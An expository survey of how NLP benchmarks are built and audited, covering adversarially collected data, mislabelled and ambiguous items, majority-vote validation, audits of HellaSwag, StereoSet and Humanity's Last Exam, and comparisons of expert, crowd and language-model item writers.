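Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped models on other adversarial tests. On Bartolo and colleagues' hardest set, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after ordinary training. But on nine of 12 other question-answering datasets, BERT did significantly better after ordinary training, by more than ten points on six of them.

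The random sample usually made better training data than the questions that had fooled the model. On SQuAD, for example, BERT gave the exact answer to 42.6% of questions after training on the questions that had fooled the model, 51.9% after training on the random sample and 56.4% after ordinary training.

One reason may be that writers avoided what BERT was good at. Of 1,130 evaluation questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Another reason may be that some writers marked the wrong answer. If a writer highlighted the wrong words, BERT's correct answer counted as an error, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

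Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Over 20 rounds, they had workers write NLI hypotheses for just ten paragraphs, using two labels, entailment and not entailment. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and at least three validators checked each one. Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 items on the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model.

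Ordinary items made the best training data for the first four rounds, but their benefit then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on items written to fool a changing model scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary items, which must therefore have scored about 79%. Adversarial items cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues did not test whether twice as many ordinary items would have closed the gap.

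The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round, with about three training questions per passage, and tested mainly on other datasets. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 usable items per paragraph and tested on the same ten paragraphs. With so many attempts, writers who had no model to fool probably began to repeat themselves, while the changing model pushed those trying to fool it towards new ideas. When Wallace and colleagues tested on outside datasets, as Kaushik and colleagues had, all three kinds of training data gave similar results. Many rounds therefore seem to help a model cover a fixed body of material, but neither study found a general advantage beyond it.

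The effect on artefacts was also smaller than it first appears. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 75.4% on Wallace and colleagues' ordinary items and 69.7% on those written against the changing model. Always choosing the more common label would score about 58.5% on the ordinary items and 54.6% on the others, so the classifier's lead over that baseline fell only from about 17 points to 15.

### Whose weaknesses does the test measure?

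A test set built entirely from one model's errors can rank other models unfairly. Suppose models A, B and C answer 1,000 valid items. A and B each get 200 wrong, and C gets 150. If the requester keeps only the 200 items that A got wrong, A scores 0%. If half of B's errors were on those items, B scores 50%. If all of C's errors were on them, C scores 25%. C is the most accurate model on the full set but ranks below B on this one because its errors overlap more with A's.

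Bowman and Dahl raise this objection to both adversarial collection and filters such as AfLite. They add that developers could exploit the flaw by training a new model only on text the original adversary model had never seen, so that the two models would make different mistakes.

Published scores show signs of this bias. RoBERTa beat XLNet on SNLI, MultiNLI and the first round of Adversarial NLI, in which writers tried to fool BERT. In the second and third rounds, in which writers tried to fool RoBERTa, XLNet led by 1.8 and 3.9 points with the same training data. Bartolo and colleagues found a similar reversal when they trained models on all their data. RoBERTa did better on questions written to fool BERT (65.1 F1 to 62.2), and BERT did better on questions written to fool RoBERTa (54.2 to 52.7). These gaps are small for test sets of about 1,000 items, but the targeted model scored lower in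 every comparison that included it.

Phang and colleagues tested a wider range of models on both benchmarks, after training them only on ordinary data. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at about chance, while the large RoBERTa used to collect the items scored well below it. Items written to fool stronger models were harder for nearly every model, so their difficulty did not come only from one model's quirks. Phang and colleagues caution that two targeted models are too few for firm conclusions about the bias.

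Some of the difficulty is specific to a single training run. By design, the BERT model that Bartolo and colleagues' writers tried to fool had answered none of the questions in its test set exactly. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data from different random starting points, it answered 18.9% of them exactly on average.

### Can new rounds and new models fix this?

Defenders of the method reply that writers need not always face the same model. In 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a website where people write items to fool a current model. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynabench* that models quickly master fixed benchmarks yet still fail on simple examples, so collection should continue as models improve. Nie and colleagues likewise say that if models master Adversarial NLI, researchers can collect another round.

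Collecting new rounds of items keeps a test hard, but each round is still unfair to the model its writers were paid to fool. Scores from different rounds also aren't comparable. Having writers try to fool several kinds of model would spread the disadvantage more evenly than using copies of RoBERTa, as Nie and colleagues did.

Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) proposes measuring instead how easily people can fool a model. This avoids scoring one model on another's errors, but the result depends on the writers as well as the model. In Adversarial NLI, the pay, the number of attempts allowed and the premises all changed between rounds, so the drop in confirmed errors from 18.3% to 8.6% does not reflect better models alone. A fair comparison would assign writers at random to different models and keep everything else the same.

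Bowman and Dahl accept competitions of roughly this kind alongside ordinary benchmarks. In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls adversarial collection promising for training data and for comparing a known set of models, but "unfixably broken" for benchmark test sets.

### Wrong labels also fool models

If an item has the wrong label, a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. Selecting items that models get wrong therefore also selects mislabelled items.

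Suppose 5% of submissions have wrong labels. The model "fails" on 90% of these and on 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, it fails on 45 of the 50 mislabelled items and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Wrong labels then make up 45 of the 235 items that fool it, or 19%, before validation. In general, their share is:

*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*)

Here *w* is the share of submissions with wrong labels, *a* is the model's failure rate on those, and *b* is its failure rate on sound items. As models improve, *b* falls and mislabelled items make up a larger share of the items that fool them. If the model fails on 5% of sound items, that share is 49%. If it fails on 1%, the share is 83%.

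Requiring an item to fool several models makes this problem worse. A sound item is rejected if any of the models answers it correctly, while a mislabelled one will probably fool them all. If the requirement lowers the chance that a sound item passes (*b*) from 20% to 10%, but the chance that a mislabelled item passes (*a*) only from 90% to 85%, the share of wrong labels among accepted items rises from 19% to 31%.

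The validation results fit this pattern. In Adversarial NLI, validators failed to confirm 38% of the apparent model errors in the first round and 51% in each of the other two, which used stronger models. Some of these items were ambiguous rather than mislabelled. In Bartolo and colleagues' data, the share of questions that validators could not answer rose from 12% to 17% as the models improved, though harder questions could also explain the rise.

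Some items that passed validation are still doubtful. In one Adversarial NLI item, the premise is that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The official label is contradiction, because "some" often implies "not all" in conversation. The model predicted entailment, which is correct in logic because "all" entails "some".

Another item concerns a 2004 horror film, *Toolbox Murders*, and the 1978 original. The hypothesis that it is "both 41 years old and 15 years old" is labelled entailment, which was correct in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that correctly rejects the hypothesis is marked wrong.

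### Humanity's Last Exam

BERT and RoBERTa are long obsolete, but researchers still select items that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. The organisers rejected questions that current models could answer, put the rest through two stages of review and later invited the public to report errors. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, on subjects from hummingbird anatomy to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew (University of Sydney, 2026).

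FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, combined expert review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

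In September 2025, Phan and colleagues revised their paper after making their own check. They estimated that experts disagreed with 18% of the official answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% under a stricter rule. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore depends on how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong.

Physics questions have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, reports a close review of 99 questions, in which 16 official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

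These rates, from 16% to 29%, are close to the 19% in the example above. With the same failure rates of 90% and 20%, an initial error rate of 4% to 8% would produce them. This does not prove that selection caused the errors, because questions at the edge of human knowledge are also hard to write and review. Auditing a random sample of the questions that the organisers rejected because models could answer them would be a better test. If selection is the main cause, the official answers to those questions should contain far fewer errors.

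Wrong answers in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 16% of a test's questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 90% of the other questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, it misses about eight of those others and loses points on up to 16 with wrong keys, so up to about two thirds of its apparent errors are errors in the key. A model that answered every question correctly would score 84%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the wrong answers.

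FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) systematically checks and revises the benchmark. It distinguishes errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution, since a question that leaves out a necessary condition is flawed even if its answer is correct.

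## What do validators catch, and which errors stay in finished test sets?

Validators usually check an item by answering it, and the requester keeps it if enough of them choose the writer's intended answer. This exposes many wrong labels, but validators can also choose the intended answer to a question that is badly written or tests the wrong thing. Some benchmarks may lack even this check, since 23% of the 39 multiple-choice datasets that Balepur and colleagues surveyed for BenchMarker reported no quality control.

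### What a majority vote does

Suppose writers submit 1,000 items, and 200 of them have a wrong label. Three validators check each item, and the requester keeps it if at least two endorse the label. If each validator endorses it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the item passes with probability:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Let *p* be 0.9 when the label is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Then 97.2% of the sound items pass, and so do 21.6% of the bad ones. The requester ends up with about 778 sound items and 43 bad ones, so the vote has cut the error rate from 20% to about 5%. Other voting rules give different results:

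| Votes needed | Sound items kept (of 800) | Bad items kept (of 200) | Wrong labels in the accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Two of three | 778 | 43 | 5.3% |
| Three of five | 793 | 33 | 3.9% |
| Three of three | 583 | 5 | 0.9% |

Requiring all three votes removes nearly every wrong label, but it also discards 217 sound items. In practice, these items would tend to be the harder ones, since people make more mistakes on them.

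The calculation assumes that validators make mistakes independently, but some items mislead almost everyone. Suppose 50 of the 200 bad items are misleading, so that each validator endorses the wrong label with probability 0.9, while for the other 150 the probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but now 53 bad items pass, and the error rate is 6.4%. Adding validators hardly helps, because the 50 misleading items pass however many people vote. The error rate levels off at 5.9%, whereas it would approach zero if mistakes were independent.

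Researchers have used larger votes to measure how often small ones go wrong. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels for each SNLI and MultiNLI development item whose official label had only three of five votes. The new majority disagreed with the official label on 25% of the 1,514 SNLI items and 32% of the 1,599 MultiNLI items. Those disagreements amount to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, not counting any changes among items with four or five matching votes.

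In one SNLI item, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. If the writer intended entailment, only two of the four validators had to agree. When 7% of people would choose entailment, at least two of four validators will do so about 3% of the time, often enough to affect many items in a large dataset.

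### Human scores on items that people agreed on

Validation also affects the human score that researchers compare with models' scores. One example is *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark in which models choose the right continuation of a text. The researchers took the openings from video captions and WikiHow guides and used the real continuations as the right answers. GPT, an early language model, wrote the wrong ones. The researchers repeatedly trained BERT to tell real endings from machine-written ones and replaced the wrong endings it recognised easily.

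Some of the surviving wrong endings were realistic enough to fool people, who scored only 60% on the video items. Mechanical Turk workers then rated each real ending alongside five machine-written ones. Over several rounds, the researchers replaced wrong endings that workers found realistic. They kept the 25,000 video contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts where workers were most likely to prefer the real ending. Human accuracy on the video items rose to 94%.

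Human accuracy rose because the researchers had removed endings and contexts that confused people. This is reasonable when an item has two good answers, but it can also remove items whose single right answer takes some thought. BERT's accuracy on the video items rose too, from 25.5% before this stage to 51.7% on the final test set, though differences in training may explain part of the increase.

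Requesters also selected validators by how often they agreed with the official answers. Zellers and colleagues excluded workers who tended to prefer machine-written endings. For *SWAG* (2018), HellaSwag's predecessor, workers lost their qualification if they ranked the official ending in the top two less than 55% of the time over at least ten HITs. Such rules mainly remove careless workers, but they also penalise anyone who notices that an official ending is poor.

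The 95.6% human score on HellaSwag comes from a majority vote of five workers. A majority vote usually scores higher than the individual workers do. Five workers who each answer 82% of items correctly would reach 95.6% by majority vote if they made mistakes independently.

Keeping only items that validators agree on and scoring people by majority vote can raise the human score substantially. Suppose one person answers 95% of 700 easy items correctly and 60% of 300 hard ones, an average of 84.5%. If the requester keeps only items that three validators all answered correctly, about 600 easy items and 65 hard ones remain. On those items, one person scores 91.6%, and the majority vote of three new people scores 95.9%.

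WinoGrande's human score of 94.0% also comes from a vote of three people, on items that had already passed validation. If the three make mistakes independently, each needs to score only about 85% for the vote to reach 94%. If they mostly get the same items wrong, one person may score close to 94%. Jev's 91.4% is below the score of the three-person vote, but it could be above what one person would get.

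Training can bring a single worker's accuracy closer to that of a majority vote. Nie, Zhou and Bansal gave workers an entry test, practice items with feedback, and hidden checks throughout the task. About 40% of applicants for the NLI task failed the entry test. The workers who stayed reached about 92% accuracy, which the researchers call comparable to that of an earlier majority vote of five. However, they measured this accuracy on items for which over 95% of people had given the same answer, so the two figures come from items of different difficulty.

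### Disagreement that more votes don't settle

Collecting more votes on an item helps only if the item has one right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether NLI items do. They took 500 pairs from five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was given the premise. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

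If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several to some of each pair's ratings, then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings. The mixture had a substantial second cluster for 20% of the pairs, and extra clusters generally improved the predictions. In one case, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Careless workers with the same habit, such as leaving the slider in the middle, could also produce a second cluster, but the researchers had already removed people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's.

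In a separate experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought it possible. Paragraphs are also more tiring to read, so inattention may explain part of the increase.

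WinoGrande discarded items on which validators saw no clearly better option. The argument for discarding them is that a test with one official answer can't score them fairly. In one SNLI item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". Of the 100 workers Nie, Zhou and Bansal asked, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. A model is marked wrong if it gives the unofficial answer, even though half the workers chose it.

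Keeping many such items can also distort comparisons between models. The leading models of 2020 were almost perfect on items with high agreement and barely better than guessing on items with low agreement, so differences between their scores depended heavily on the items with the least certain labels.

The argument against discarding these items is that people often draw different conclusions from ordinary language, and a test without such items can't show this. Both groups of researchers would keep them and ask models to predict how people's answers divide. On the parachute item, a model would do best by giving each answer a probability of 50%. Measuring how answers divide takes many more votes, though. Nie, Zhou and Bansal paid up to 50 cents for ten labels, or about $5 for an item's 100 labels. WinoGrande's three validators cost nine cents per item.

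Some disagreements between workers come from mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect judgments about phrases such as "started the book", where the reader has to supply an activity such as reading. Workers disagreed because some had trouble imagining a different scenario, but usually only one label was correct. Treating all their votes as valid opinions would leave the mistakes in the test set. A requester could show validators the scenario they missed and see whether they change their answers.

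For a benchmark that reports accuracy, the best compromise is probably to leave split items out of the main score and publish them separately with all their votes.

### Wrong labels and broken questions

Audits of finished benchmarks have found four main kinds of fault in individual items. Validators who only answer the items are likely to catch some of these faults and miss others.

| Fault | Does answering the item expose it? | What else could expose it? |
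|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Usually, unless most people make the same mistake | An expert check |
| Ambiguity | Sometimes, but a small vote can agree by chance | More votes, or asking whether another answer is defensible |
| Bad writing | Rarely, because people can often answer anyway | Separate questions about the wording and the options |
| Failure to measure the named concept | No | A clear definition, and reviewers who compare each item with it |

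Broken questions seem to be much more common than wrong labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information or had several plausible answers.

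In the 14 text-only benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions (10%) and corrected 26 labels (0.8%). One wrong label was for a maths problem that begins "You had 14 bags" and asks how many bags there are, to which the official answer was 2. One of the removed problems mentioned ten cattle stalls at first and twenty later.

These counts are minimums, because the researchers did not inspect questions where every model gave the official answer. That answer could still be wrong, since models, like human validators, can share a misreading.

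Three reading benchmarks, SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, had the most problems. Vendrow and colleagues removed 193 of the 750 questions they sampled from these. Many questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. SQuAD2.0 also deliberately includes questions that the passage does not answer, and some writers produced these by changing a word in an existing question, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A validator could correctly report that the passage does not answer this, so the question would pass a vote on its label.

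Faulty items caused 77% to 91% of the apparent errors that models available by early 2025 made on the three reading benchmarks. The share should be larger for stronger models.

HellaSwag also has few wrong labels. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 items in its public validation set. On a sample, the model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. It found a better answer than the official one in 1.1% of items, and more than one correct option in 8.0%.

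Other estimates for HellaSwag are higher. BenchMarker's AI judges found several correct options in 18% of the items they sampled, and a 2023 blog post estimated from 300 items that 36% contained errors of some kind. Much of this variation probably comes from how strictly each audit defines an error. The low rate of wrong labels suggests that HellaSwag's workers did well at their task, which was to recognise the best ending.

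### Writing that gives the answer away

Bad writing was far more common in HellaSwag. Gemini flagged something utterly implausible in at least one wrong ending in 85.1% of items. One such ending advised using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", which is absurd in any context, while a good wrong ending should conflict with the context it is given. Validation probably made the problem worse, because the researchers kept the wrong endings that workers liked least.

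Gemini also found language errors in 24.1% of right endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. Part of this gap arises because each set contains three endings. If every wrong ending had a 24.1% chance of an error, about 56% of the sets would contain one. The remaining 12-point difference still gives models a cue.

Chizhov and colleagues tested how much the context matters by removing it. On average, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. The researchers go too far in concluding that the context plays no decisive role in these cases, because a model may have used the context to find the right answer the first time and then found it again without the context. The endings give away a lot, but the context still helps. One version of Qwen 2.5 was right on 70% of items without the context and 92% with it.

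BenchMarker measures writing more broadly, using 19 rules that educators apply to exam questions, such as clear wording, plausible wrong options and a single best answer. Balepur and colleagues checked its AI judges against human labels, most of them for writing errors. On writing errors in AI benchmarks, the best single judge matched the human labels 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "no flaw", so the rates BenchMarker produces are rough.

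Education researchers consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more of the rules. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, over 90% of sampled items seemed to break at least two, including every sampled HellaSwag item. Questions from student exams had fewer such errors than those written by crowd workers or produced automatically.

The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 75% on items with at least two writing errors and 83% on the rest. For Social IQa the figures were 79% and 97%. The flawed items may also be harder for other reasons, so bad writing may not explain the whole gap.

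Removing the flawed items also changed the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Random subsets of the same size changed the ranking less. The leading models had been within about one point of each other, so a modest change in the items reordered them.

Validators might catch some of these faults if they were asked about the writing, but they would need training. Balepur and colleagues did not use crowd workers for their human labels because an earlier study found that crowd workers disagreed with experts on 25% of judgments about question quality.

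Repairs can also make other faults more common. Filtering HellaSwag to create GoldenSwag cut the share of items with several correct options from 18% to 4%, but raised the share whose question and options do not fit together grammatically from 68% to 79%.

### Items that measure something else

An item can have a clear answer and good grammar but still fail to test what the benchmark is meant to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for example, are supposed to show whether a language model reproduces stereotypes. Their items are based on sentences and phrases from crowd workers, and each pairs a stereotype with a contrasting version. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype, and the ideal is 50%.

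In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) drew up a list of faults and checked random samples of 100 pairs from each dataset for them. Only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs sample had none of the faults, and the figures for StereoSet's two kinds of item were 6% and 0%. The list is strict, but ignoring basic faults such as misspellings and mismatched sentence lengths raises the three figures only to between 7% and 10%.

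The paper takes its title from a StereoSet item labelled as a test of racial stereotypes. The item begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" and has two alternative continuations, which describe an exchange student as a star of either the art shows or the football team. Neither continuation relates to salmon or expresses an obvious stereotype about race.

Another item compares "poor" with "rich" in "Vince was poor / rich so he had very little money". A model should rate the "poor" version as more likely because the "rich" version makes no sense, but the benchmark would count that as bias.

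Some faults come from the design. One StereoSet pair describes a mother as either "caring" or "mean". The pair can't test for the more harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because it changes the description and not the person.

Validators could have caught the salmon item if asked whether both sentences were about the group named in the label. For other decisions, validators need a definition of a stereotype, but Blodgett and colleagues found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they measured. More votes don't help when each validator has to guess the standard. The researchers suggest involving experts and people who have experienced the harms in question.

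NYU MLL, the New York University group that released *CrowS-Pairs*, now tells users in the dataset's notes that the audit found significant problems with noise and reliability.

### Patterns across the whole set

Some faults are visible only across many items, like the overuse of "sleeping" in SNLI's contradictions. In CrowS-Pairs, writers often used "white" as the contrasting group, regardless of the original group. Blodgett and colleagues found 18 pairs that replace "poor" with "white" and seven that replace "mentally ill" with "white". One such pair could be a slip, but together they show that many writers treated white people as the default.

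Finding these patterns requires counts over the whole dataset. Chizhov and colleagues released BenCheck, a program that compares the lengths of right and wrong options, counts how often each position is correct, and tests a model without the question. In WinoGrande's development set, the first option is correct in 628 items and the second in 639, so position barely helps predict the answer. Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8% when it saw only the options. This is weak evidence that the options contain no cues, because the model scored just 58.9% with the sentence included and may have been too poor at the task to use one.

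Counts can also show which topics a benchmark covers too little. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that StereoSet's categories differ greatly in size, with religion and gender underrepresented. A model that improves on the larger categories can therefore get a better overall score while remaining just as biased about religion.

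## Do experts, language models or found text give cleaner items than the crowd?

Instead of using crowd writers, benchmark builders can have experts, students or a language model write the items, or look for suitable sentences in existing text. These options matter more now that Mechanical Turk has closed, although other crowd platforms remain.

### Word association in expert-written items

Experts wrote the Winograd Schema Challenge and tried to avoid word associations. For example, they had a delivery truck rather than a race car zoom past a school bus, because a truck has no special link to "fast".

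Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, checked how well the experts had succeeded. They showed three native English speakers only the two candidates and the clause with the pronoun, such as "the tree", "the roof" and "get it repaired". In 37 of the 273 sentences (13.5%), all three saw a strong link between the clause and one candidate but not the other. This count is conservative because it required all three to agree, and they disagreed about another 42 sentences.

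The best system tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, scored 91.9% on the 37 sentences that word association helps solve and 65.7% on the rest. Its overall score was 69.2%, so word association raised it by only 3.5 points.

Experts also had trouble deciding what counts as word association. One sentence in *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, the online list of the experts' items, reads "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous." A web search in 2012 gave about 500 million results for "famous map" and 250 million for "famous building", so the experts kept the item. Trichelair and colleagues' annotators still thought that "famous" pointed to the building. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom were involved in the challenge, concede in their review *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the rule was never precise, because it does not specify which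 texts to count words in.

WinoGrande's crowd-written items did better than the experts' items on Elazar and colleagues' partial-input tests, but validators and AfLite had already removed most of the crowd's items. Nobody filtered the experts' items in this way. A fair comparison would need the rate of word association in WinoGrande's 77,000 original questions, but Sakaguchi and colleagues did not publish that rate.

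### The price of an expert's time

Ernest Davis wrote most of the experts' items in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month. He reliably produced three pairs an hour, according to Kocijan and colleagues, and was somewhat slower when he wrote another 60 in 2015.

The main difficulty was that English restricts what a pronoun can refer to in ways that are hard to predict. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of the trophy sentence that ends in "too small", where "it" can mean the suitcase, but not if the writer first adds that the trophy is an awkward shape. Davis and his colleagues dropped several ideas because they could not find a natural wording.

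At $15 an hour, Davis's three pairs an hour would cost $5 a pair, compared with the $0.40 that WinoGrande paid. But most of the crowd's questions never reached the final benchmark. Writing and validating all 77,000 cost about $22,000 before Amazon's fee, or $1.80 for each of the 12,282 questions kept. Davis's questions would cost $2.50 each at $15 an hour, or $10 each at a more realistic $60.

Writing 12,282 questions at Davis's speed would take about 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work. If one person wrote them all, the questions would also have little variety. Davis wrote more than half of the online collection, and some of its items are very similar. In one, John hears a man humming in a library, and either John is "annoyed" or the man is "annoying". In the next, John sees a man juggling watermelons in a park, and either John is "impressed" or the man is "impressive".

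### Thirty undergraduates with looser rules

Students cost less than professors and are easier to train than an anonymous crowd. For *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, Rahman and Ng (2012) had 30 undergraduates write twin sentences, and another student checked each pair. The 941 accepted pairs include the one about lions, zebras and predators.

The students had to join two clauses with a connective such as "because" and use a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either candidate. The rules did not forbid word association. They also allowed the whole second clause to change, as in "Keith fired Blaine but he did not regret" and "Keith fired Blaine although he is diligent", so any word in that clause could be a cue, rather than just one changed word.

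Rahman and Ng's own system used such cues. It searched the web for "lions are predators" and "zebras are predators" and compared the number of results. Combining this with many other features, it reached 73% accuracy when existing systems did little better than guess.

*An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) describes the students' set as probably easier than the experts' because it contains more biases. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) also calls it easier and notes that its rules were looser. The comparison therefore does not show that students write worse items than experts. Testing that would require giving both groups the same rules.

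### Pairing sentences that already exist

If artefacts come from people writing to a label, one solution is to use sentences that nobody wrote for the test. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, compared this approach with crowd writing for NLI. They collected pairs in three ways:

- Mechanical Turk workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, as in MultiNLI.
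- A program searched news or Wikipedia for two similar sentences, and workers labelled the pair.
- A program took an English Wikipedia sentence and a matching one in another language, such as German or Japanese, and translated the second into English. Workers then labelled the pair.

Vania and colleagues spent the same amount on the found pairs as on the written pairs from the same kind of text, and aimed to pay workers $15 an hour. Labelling a pair cost 15 to 17.5 cents and writing a hypothesis cost 30 to 40 cents, so they got about twice as many found pairs. They then trained RoBERTa on each set.

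| Source of pairs | Training pairs | Word overlap in entailments | Word overlap in contradictions | Average accuracy on nine NLI tests | Effect on five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 2,734 | 23.5% | 18.4% | 56.6% | +0.3 points |
| Written, Wikipedia | 2,740 | 31.2% | 23.4% | 53.6% | −0.5 points |
| Similar sentences, news | 6,627 | 46.6% | 21.8% | 52.8% | −3.9 points |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 6,174 | 52.7% | 31.7% | 53.8% | −5.3 points |
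| Translated, Wikipedia | 6,189 | 41.3% | 20.0% | 48.7% | −3.7 points |

The last column shows how much NLI training changed RoBERTa's average score. Vania and colleagues concluded that crowd writing was still the best option. The evidence for this is weaker with Wikipedia text, where similar sentences did as well as written ones on the NLI tests, though three of those nine tests used found pairs. More than half of the 5.3-point loss also came from a single task, and with BERT all five sets raised the average by similar amounts, 0.5 to 0.9 points.

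Found pairs had fewer of the familiar artefacts. "Never" and "no" were among the strongest signs of contradiction in the written news pairs, but neither was in the top three in any set of found pairs. In the similar sentences from Wikipedia, the strongest signs were "census" and "population", presumably because two sentences about different towns give different figures.

A hypothesis-only classifier scored 47.8% on the written news pairs, about ten points more than always choosing the most common label would score. It did no better than that baseline on the other four sets, but a classifier may miss many cues when it has only a few thousand training pairs.

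A hypothesis-only classifier also cannot detect the main artefact in the found pairs, which is a difference in word overlap between labels. Word overlap in the table is the share of a pair's distinct words that occur in both sentences. In the found pairs it was much higher for entailments than for contradictions, so a model could often recognise an entailment by counting shared words. Some of this difference is natural, since sentences with the same meaning tend to use the same words, but it was far smaller in the written pairs.

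Found pairs were also slightly harder to label. In the test sets, 12% to 16% of found pairs had no label with at least three of five votes, compared with 10% to 13% of written pairs. Some pairs contained translation errors. In one, Marcus Claudius abducts "her" on "her" way to school in the original sentence, but "him" on "his" way in the translation.

Researchers have also built pronoun questions from found text. KnowRef contains more than 8,000 of them, taken from 100 million sentences on Reddit, Wikipedia and a film subtitle site, according to *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*. But a found sentence does not come with a twin that has the opposite answer, so somebody would still have to write one to cancel out cues in the shared words.

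### Giving SNLI's instructions to a language model

Early items written partly by language models had obvious artefacts. In SWAG, people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Trichelair and colleagues found that BERT picked the right ending 70.0% of the time without seeing the context, compared with 80.9% when it saw the context and 25% by chance.

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested language models as direct replacements for the crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the workers' instructions and about a third of SNLI's training captions. They checked 300 labels from each source by hand and trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone.

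| Writer | Labels judged correct | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% |

GPT-4 made about as few labelling errors as the crowd, but nearly every answer could be guessed from its hypotheses alone. Proebsting and Poliak also tried Google's PaLM 2 but dropped it because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

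The models used the same strategies as people. For entailments, GPT-4 wrote general words such as "person" and "outdoors", and for neutral hypotheses it added purposes and friends not mentioned in the premise. For contradictions it often moved the people to a swimming pool, and more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". Mistral most often wrote "sitting on a bench".

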